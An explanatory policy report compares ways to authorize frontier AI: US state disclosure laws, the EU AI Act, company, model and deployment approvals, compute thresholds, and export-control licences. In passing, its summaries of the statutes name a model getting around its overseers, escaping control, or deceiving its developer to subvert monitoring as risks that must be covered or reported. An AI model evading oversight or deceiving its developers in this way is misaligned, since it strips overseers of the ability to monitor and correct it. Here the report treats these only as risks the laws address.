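# Licensing AI developers or approving each model: how frontier AI could be authorized, and what export controls show

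## What it means to license frontier AI, and what the law requires now

Frontier AI licensing is the proposal that companies should need a government's permission before they build or release the most capable AI systems. Governments already require permission for new medicines and nuclear plants, and since 2023 some legislators, researchers and AI companies have argued for doing the same for AI. As of the end of 2026, no state or federal law in the US requires a licence to release a model, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. US and EU laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish a safety plan, write a report on each new model, and promptly notify the authorities when something goes badly wrong.

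### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators have defined the term more precisely, by the amount of computation used in training. In California, New York and Illinois, it covers any "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

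This threshold is a trigger, the fact that brings someone under a rule. Its main attraction is that a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it, though this is harder for outsiders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models over the line: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number is probably higher, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

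Training produces a large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers offer hosted models, keeping the weights on servers they control and letting customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) gives Meta's Llama models as the example, since anyone could download and modify them once they were online. The owner of a hosted model can add a filter, cut off a customer, or shut the model down if a regulator orders it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, so permission to publish them is, in practice, close to permanent.

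### A licence and the rules that resemble one

A licence is permission that a person or company must have before they can lawfully begin or continue an activity. The requirement is meaningful only if some authority can refuse permission.

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to release it. Under a licensing law, it needs the authority's approval first, and releasing the model without approval is illegal even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a registration law, the company sends in its name, address and owners and can then release the model. The authority learns who is in the business but doesn't approve or refuse the release. Under a disclosure law, the company must publish something, perhaps its test results, but it can release the model even if those results are alarming.

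A safety standard regulates a company's conduct directly. The first version of New York's frontier AI law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such rule. Under a rule like that, the company judges for itself whether it complies, and the state may later disagree and take it to court. Liability applies only after a model hurts people, who can then sue. Nobody checks the model beforehand, but the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the company careful.

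Supporters of licensing think the prospect of paying damages is too weak a deterrent when the possible harm is very large. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in January 2024 that if some AI harms could be severe, a regime that makes sure developers build safely may suit the problem better than one that applies only after the harm. The argument depends on the licensing authority being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and Smith conceded that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy and that the federal government lacked machine-learning expertise. If the regulator cannot tell the difference, a license is weak evidence that a model is safe, and applicants still have to wait for it.

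People also use the word "licensing" loosely. Smith at one point describes it as making developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. That is registration plus a standard, unless the body can also refuse permission. Elsewhere he proposes licensing in the full sense, where a developer gets a licence to deploy a model only after demonstrating that it behaves safely.

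### Proposals since 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Both proposals would require permission in advance, but a drug-style review covers one product at a time, while a licence of the kind Altman described could cover all of a developer's work.

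The senators who led the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September calling for a licensing regime for advanced models. It did not become law. Three years later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

Smith's article built on the 2023 proposals by asking which stages of the work a licence would cover: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, or deploying it. Microsoft, which supplied the hardware OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI might then need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a developer could need a single licence before starting any development, with conditions that applied throughout.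 Or the law could require a licence only for deployment and refuse it to anyone who had trained the model carelessly. Smith doubted that focusing on deployment alone would be enough, because a foreign state could steal a model from an insecure data centre long before its release. He also warned that overbroad rules might lock in the dominance of a few companies.

Legislators then moved the other way. California's SB 1047, which was not a licensing bill, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and would also have imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. CSIS judges that since then the heaviest state proposals have failed, while those close to what companies already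 did have become law.

### The three state laws

Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, law firm bulletin, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require yearly outside audits. Of the three, only California's law is in effect as of December 2026, since the New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027.

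All three use the same two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties.

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document, usually called a safety framework, sets out the developer's own rules for testing its models and for what it will do when they show dangerous abilities. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company watches for, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The company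 must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

The catastrophic risks in question are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

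Each new model then needs a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish it and release the model at the same time.

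California also requires large developers to summarize, normally every three months, the risks from models they use internally, which may never be released to the public. It fines a large developer for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though the company writes the promise itself and may not keep it. The penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers, so they set no fine for a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold and fails to meet its reporting duties.

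The states differ mainly in these details:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Notice of a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Filing required in order to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
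| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all of them, the deadline falls to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

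New York comes closest to a licence, at least in its wording. Section 1428 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. In practice this is registration, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the section gives the office no ground for turning down a company that supplies them. A developer could also ignore the requirement fairly cheaply. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large", although the state can also publish the list of who has filed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence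 Safety Measures Act* has almost the same provision.

The Illinois audit has more substance. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must get unredacted documents, and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the statute, which include following its own framework. The auditor does not certify that any model is safe, and developers don't have to wait for the result before releasing one.

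Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but disclosure protects people only if somebody acts on it, and none of the three statutes gives an official the power to hold back a model.

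### The European Union

The EU sets lower thresholds than the US. According to CSIS, basic duties on technical documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ operations, and stricter duties begin at 10²⁵, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it thinks poses a systemic risk. Developers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

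The Act states these duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign the code commit to a company-wide safety and security framework and a separate report on each model, sent to the AI Office around the time of release. The code also calls for outside evaluation, unless a model resembles one already accepted as safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not evaluate their own models.

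The range of harms is also wider and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The reporting deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, a power the American states lack. But that power applies only after release, and developers do not need the AI Office's approval beforehand.

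### Federal law, and the open question

Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The state laws accept equivalent federal standards in place of some of their own duties. In California, for example, a developer could meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has designated that rule.

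The executive branch has acted on frontier AI without a new statute. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government access to models before release, and an export-control order of June 12, 2026 cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say a pending Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach by requiring approval before release. If they are right, the largest developers already face something like a permission system.

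A licensing statute would have to specify what a developer needs permission for. Under existing laws, the published framework covers the company and the transparency report covers a single model. A legislature that wanted the power to refuse permission could build it on either document, or on the particular way a company offers its model to users.

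## Three things a regulator can authorize: a company, a model or a deployment

A company licence authorizes a developer as an organization. It covers many models or releases, including some the developer has not yet designed, as long as the developer meets set conditions. A regulator that grants one has to examine who owns the company, how it tests its models and protects their weights, and whether its staff follow its rules.

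A model approval authorizes one named model after a review. The developer's record may help, but the decision depends mainly on what the model can do and how it behaves in tests. A developer that trains another model has to apply again.

A deployment approval authorizes one way of using or offering a model, such as public access or use by named customers. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. Under a company licence, the developer can release the model once it passes the checks that the licence requires the developer to run. Under model approval, the regulator reviews the model and accepts or rejects it. Under deployment approval, the regulator can let fifty vetted security firms use the model and still refuse to let the developer offer it to the public.

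Deployment approvals can be very narrow. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a blueprint by a single engineer, treats a deployment as a combination of six things: the model, its data, the actions the system can take, the human oversight, the technical controls (including shutdown) and the intended use. A regulator would judge that combination for one jurisdiction and one field, such as health care in the EU. It would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and refuse it if any score fell below a set threshold. (This would work only if a high risk score meant low risk, but Saparning defines it the other way round.) An operator that moved the same system from a hospital to a bank would need a new approval.

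### The trigger and the permission

A legislature also has to choose the trigger, which determines who needs permission. This choice is separate from what the permission covers, but the two are easy to confuse because "regulate companies, not models" could refer to either.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour regulating developers over regulating models, and they separate the question of which companies to cover from the question of what to require of them. Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what a covered company would have to do. The possible duties range from publishing test results to oversight like that of nuclear plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

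A regulator can also use a fact about one model to decide whether to regulate the whole company. In a variant that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, a developer that has trained a single model with 10²⁶ operations comes under rules on all its risky activities. The rules cover even matters that have little to do with that model, such as screening staff who might sabotage the company's systems.

New York's original RAISE Act selected developers by their spending on computing power, then restricted the release of each model. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer had to have spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million overall. The March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with the revenue test that California uses.

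A model can also trigger a requirement that applies only to that model. Toner and Fist, summarizing 2023 workshops held by two Washington research groups, describe a registry in which a developer would have to register a large model before anyone could legally use, sell or buy it.

| Trigger | What the rule covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company's spending on AI | The company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test, if a legislature attached a licence to it |
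| Training compute | The model | The registry in Toner and Fist, if the registrar could refuse a model |
| Training compute | The company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's variant, in which one large model brings in the whole developer |
| Training compute and company's revenue | The company | New York's disclosure statement, required from 2027 |
| Company's spending on compute | Each frontier model | New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
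| Proposed use | The deployment | Saparning's certificate |

Only Saparning's certificate is a permission as proposed. The other rows would become permissions only if an official could say no.

Company-level control could also come from a body other than a government agency. The executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, and an article in Lawfare proposes that the organization's rules bind every frontier developer with the force of law, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court.

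A government can also control models without publishing what triggers that control. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI legislation, asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, developers already face control model by model and cannot work out in advance which models will be affected.

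### Four kinds of threshold

Most triggers are thresholds, where the regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds.

- **Developer** thresholds use a fact about the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules, for instance, excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping.
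- **Cost** thresholds use what went into building the model, which in practice has mostly meant computing power.
- **Model** thresholds use how the model performs, for example on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. The comparison here is the legal limit on lead in children's products.
- **Impact** thresholds use the model's reach. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

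Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups should use company size, while one worried about misuse of dangerous capabilities should test for those capabilities. They also consider when the criterion can be assessed, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Timing matters most for licensing, because a developer learns a model's test scores only after training it, and its number of users later still. A government that wants to require permission for training therefore has to use a developer or cost threshold, which a company can work out in advance. The EU already relies on advance estimates. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the computing power before the main training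 run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model is going to pass 10²⁵ operations.

Computing power is also easier for outsiders to check than training data. Data centre operators can see how much computing power a customer uses, but outsiders usually cannot see the training data at all. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if each company decides for itself whether a law applies to it, many may decide that it does not, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

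Each of the four kinds has weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model and because such measures also catch big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. They advise against using computing power alone but suggest it as an inexpensive first filter. Tests for dangerous capabilities fit the purpose better, but experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under stricter rules, the company has a reason not to look for it.

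The California legislature combined a cost threshold with a generic developer threshold, annual revenue. This addresses one of the report's concerns, because a supermarket chain with enormous revenue is not covered unless it trains a frontier model. But a lab with little revenue and a very capable model still escapes the heavier duties, which was the report's other concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test has a similar gap, and they concede that it could be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the leaders.

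### Why "frontier model" is hard to define in law

Toner and Fist point out that people use "frontier" in two senses. It can mean the most capable current models, a group that changes every few months. It can also mean every model above some level of danger, a group that only grows and will in time include models far behind the best ones.

A compute threshold captures neither sense directly. Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. How to count computing power is also unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power it uses to generate synthetic training data, and whether it should count computing power twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

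Such a definition can miss dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Developers can also give a small model much of a larger one's ability, for instance through distillation, which means training it on the larger model's outputs. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped them.

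The same definition can also cover too many models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure looks high, given that Epoch could identify only three in May 2026, though developers' secrecy makes any count uncertain.

Successive drafts of SB 1047 guarded first against covering too few models and then against covering too many. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have included efficient small models. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so that large models would no longer be covered if cheaper computing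 brought their cost below that amount.

The EU tries to handle both errors case by case. The Commission can add smaller models to its upper tier, and it can exempt a larger one if the provider shows that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof and must meet the tier's duties while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards is not enough to get an exemption, because the Commission considers a dangerous model part of the tier even if its safeguards are good.

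Another approach, used in American chemicals law, is to regulate what is unfamiliar. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a licence to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning any substance missing from a government list. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a frontier model could similarly be one whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and that it could leave the category once they do, though someone would have to decide when that was.

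Any of these definitions will need updating, and the US has a poor record of updating such definitions. In the 1990s, export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and Bullock and colleagues judge that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

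An agency that wants to change a definition usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take several months to several years. White House review can add several more months. The new definition can also be challenged in court, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a court would probably choose whichever reading it found more faithful to the statute.

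Congress can avoid much of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term. But a power to change the number of operations might not let the agency replace operations with a better measure, and a very broad power could exceed the constitutional limits on what Congress may delegate.

California gave no agency such a power. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's authority to adjust which developers the law covers and instead required yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027. Under AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues raised the same practical matters.

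Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, write a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. Such a definition could work for approval before release, but it would be a poor basis for permission to train, since nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

### Hard cases

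If a developer fine-tunes an approved model, perhaps to make it better at biology, a company licence still covers the result. A model approval covers it only if the result counts as the same model. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run, before or after release, as work on one model. An approval with that scope would remain valid however much the provider fine-tuned the model, and could end up covering abilities that no official had reviewed. The EU's upper-tier duties avoid this problem because they require providers to assess risks continuously and don't depend on a single approval.

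California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version and lets each large developer explain in its own framework what that means. This is tolerable for a disclosure law, but in an approval system it would let the applicant decide when it had to apply. Requiring a fresh review for every small change would overwhelm the regulator. The final version of SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule is clear, but fine-tuning far below those thresholds can still change how a model behaves.

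If a model keeps learning while people use it and its weights change daily, an approval based on tests of one fixed set of weights is out of date within a day. Extending the approval to all later versions turns it into approval of the developer's method of updating, which is close to a company licence. A computing-power threshold for requiring approval also becomes a problem, because counting all the computing power used to run such a model would eventually push even modest systems over it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in their systems, so that nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A deployment approval could remain valid if it relied on limits that hold whatever the weights are, such as which databases the system can reach and who can shut it down. Saparning would let regulators suspend or revoke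 a certificate when a model drifts.

**Many small models working together.** A company might run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them near a compute threshold. It might also pair a capable general agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from the pair. Approving each model separately misses this. A compute trigger may never bring the models under review, and may even encourage developers to split a system into smaller models. Toner and Fist compare the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to break large payments into smaller ones. A deployment approval fits better because it can cover the assembled system. A company licence also fits better if it is triggered by something other than the size of a single model.

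**A model used only inside the company.** California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A deployment approval using that definition would never apply to a model that the developer kept for its own use, for example to trade on financial markets or help design its next model. A model approval required only before release would not apply either. A company licence would cover such a model, as would a model approval required before training or heavy internal use.

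**A stranger's modification of downloadable weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and a stranger can alter them without the developer's knowledge. The developer's company licence gives the regulator no authority over that person, who is probably too small to need a licence. The model approval covers the original, and in the EU the modified version usually escapes separate regulation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than most hobbyists could use. American state law is less clear, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

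After a model is published, a deployment approval can still cover someone else who uses it to run a public service, if the authorities can find them. Otherwise, control is only useful before publication, and the review has to consider what other people could turn the model into. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, took that approach by defining dangerous models broadly, to include those that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards.

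Of the three, a company licence is the most vulnerable when a developer splits up or is bought. A developer could spread its research budget over several subsidiaries so that none of them passed a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that the trick would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers. The state laws address this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning any firm that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. Under the same rule, a small lab that has trained a frontier model could become a "large" developer just because a company with high revenue bought it.

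A genuine sale is harder to handle, because the regulator vetted the old owners and managers, and a licence that passed automatically to the buyer would authorize people the regulator had not checked. New York's registration rule partly addresses this. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement, which includes its ownership structure, whenever a material change occurs. A sale affects a model approval less, because the weights stay the same. But if the regulator approved the model partly because the old owner guarded the weights well and watched for misuse, the buyer has to show that it will do the same.

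## General and specific export licences

Governments have long faced a similar choice over exports. Some goods, software and know-how, such as advanced chips and radars, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A government can check each sale of these items before it happens, give one company standing permission to make many sales, or publish terms under which anyone may sell. The US, the UK and the EU all use more than one of these methods and publish figures on the results.

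### How the US decides on an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Suppose a company wants to sell a powerful laser to a laboratory in India. It first looks for the laser on the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which describes items by their technical characteristics and gives each a code. A company that isn't sure of the code can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations that covers applications. Each code comes with reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear proliferation, which determine the countries the company needs a licence to ship to. The laser might need a licence for India but not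 for Canada.

Even ordinary items can need a licence if they are going to certain recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organizations and people that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor sent about 1,650 power controllers and similar parts to Huawei, which is on that list, without a licence. None of the parts was on the control list, but the company agreed in June 2025 to pay a penalty of $4.25 million, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. An item can also need a licence because of its intended use, for instance if the buyer is working on chemical weapons. And BIS can notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter.

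A company can sometimes make a sale that requires a licence without applying for one, because the US regulations contain licence exceptions. These are the American form of a general licence, and any exporter can use one if the sale meets its published conditions. Exporters who use exceptions still have paperwork, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *2025 Supporting Statement 0694-0137* (2025) estimates how much reporting and record-keeping they do under many of them.

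If no exception fits, the company applies for a specific licence. BIS has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, return it because the sale needs no licence, or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy can review any application. They have 30 days to recommend an answer, and BIS treats a department that doesn't reply in time and give its reasons as having no objection.

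When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair has 14 days to decide. A department that disagrees with the decision has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days. The department then has 5 days to appeal to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes within 11 days, and 5 more to appeal to the President. With the 9 days and the 30 days at the start, this adds up to 90 days, the limit for either deciding an application or sending it to the President. The 90 days don't include time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for officials to check on the buyer, and an applicant doesn't automatically get a licence if BIS misses the deadline.

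The process works well only if the departments share information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that BIS kept its assessments of foreign buyers on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff could open. Officials outside BIS said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute process and get the full file. Defense officials also named seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, and said that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. Defense learned of the removals only when its staff looked up old cases as precedents. An AI regulator that relied on CAISI for tests and on intelligence agencies for information about threats could easily have the same problem.

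### What each licence fixes and leaves open

A specific licence from BIS covers the items, uses and parties that the applicant described, generally for four years. It also caps the quantity and total value of goods, but not of software or technology, presumably because a count of copies means little. If a party named on the licence comes under new ownership, the exporter is supposed to apply again. An AI licensing system could likewise require a new application when a developer is sold.

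The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines three main types of export licence. A standard individual licence covers a set quantity of specified items for one named recipient. An open individual licence is a bulk licence that lets one company make many shipments of specified items to specified countries. The company may not have to name its customers or quantities in advance, but it must supply that information while the licence lasts. An open general licence is a published permission that any exporter can use after registering online.

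| | Items | Countries | Recipients | Quantity | Duration | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US specific licence | Stated | Stated | Named | Capped for goods only | Usually 4 years | Records, and visits to some buyers |
| UK standard individual licence | Stated | Stated | Named | Capped | Usually 2 years, or until the quantity runs out | Proof that temporary exports came back |
| UK open individual licence | Stated | Stated | Sometimes named | Open | Usually 5 years | Yearly return on use; audits |
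| UK open general licence | Stated | Stated | Open, within the published terms | Open, within the published terms | Until the government withdraws it | Audits |

The EU has close equivalents. Regulation 2021/821, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, defines an individual authorization as one that lets a single exporter send one or more items to a single recipient. A global authorization, the EU's bulk licence, also belongs to a single exporter, but it covers a whole type or category of items and can include several recipients or countries. A general authorization lets any exporter that meets its conditions export to certain countries. Member states issue the individual and global authorizations, and practice varies between them because the regulation lets each state settle the details of global authorizations.

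The regulation also lets a national authority require permission to export an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses. Officials can therefore control dangerous products they didn't foresee, but only if they learn of a sale in time to stop it.

### Trusting a category or trusting a company

A general licence covers a category of trade, such as the sale of certain electronics to Norway, that the government has judged safe whoever the seller is. The government may know nothing about an exporter using the licence except that the exporter has registered. Before granting a bulk licence, the government judges the particular exporter, which can then make sales that no official sees beforehand.

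In the EU, the use of general licences depends heavily on the destination. One of the eight EU-wide general authorizations, EU001, covers exports to ten friendly countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. In 2024 it accounted for 99% of the value of trade under all eight, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). More than 12,000 exporters used EU general authorizations that year. China, which is not on the EU001 list, was the largest destination for individual authorizations, with 36% of their value.

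Bulk licences depend on the exporter. To qualify for a global authorization, a company must submit its internal compliance programme, its own system for following the rules. British officials seem to be choosier about bulk licences than standard ones. In 2025 they issued 247 open individual licences and rejected 44, or about 15% of the applications they decided, while they refused about 5% of applications for standard licences. A company that fails to get an open licence can still apply for standard licences for the same goods, so a rejection in effect means that officials want to review its sales one at a time.

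A bulk licence is therefore the closer parallel to licensing an AI developer, because in both cases the authority examines an organization and then lets it act repeatedly without applying again. A general licence is more like a rule that lets anyone release a model below a certain size without being examined.

A bulk licence still covers only the kinds of item it lists, and only for the countries or customers it allows. British officials can remove a country from an open licence and make the exporter apply separately for each sale there. A company licence that let an AI developer release any future model to anyone would be much broader. The nearest AI equivalent of a bulk licence would cover certain kinds of model and certain ways of offering them, such as hosted access for businesses, but not the publication of weights.

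Some permissions mix the two kinds of trust. Any exporter can use the EU's general authorization for sending software and technology to other companies in its group, provided it has an internal compliance programme (UK Government, 2021). Under the US validated end-user programme, BIS vets a foreign buyer so that suppliers can ship to it without specific licences.

### Applications, waiting times and approvals

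BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, took 38 days on average and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The agency's report for fiscal 2025 gives no overall approval rate.

Explanations for the slowdown differ. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews. Critics in Congress blame the bureau's current leadership. In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they complain that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff and cite reports that BIS has held routine applications indefinitely. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also links the slower pace to staff turnover and the shutdown. But the average had already reached 60 days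 in 2024, before the shutdown and the change of leadership, so most of the slowdown must have some other cause.

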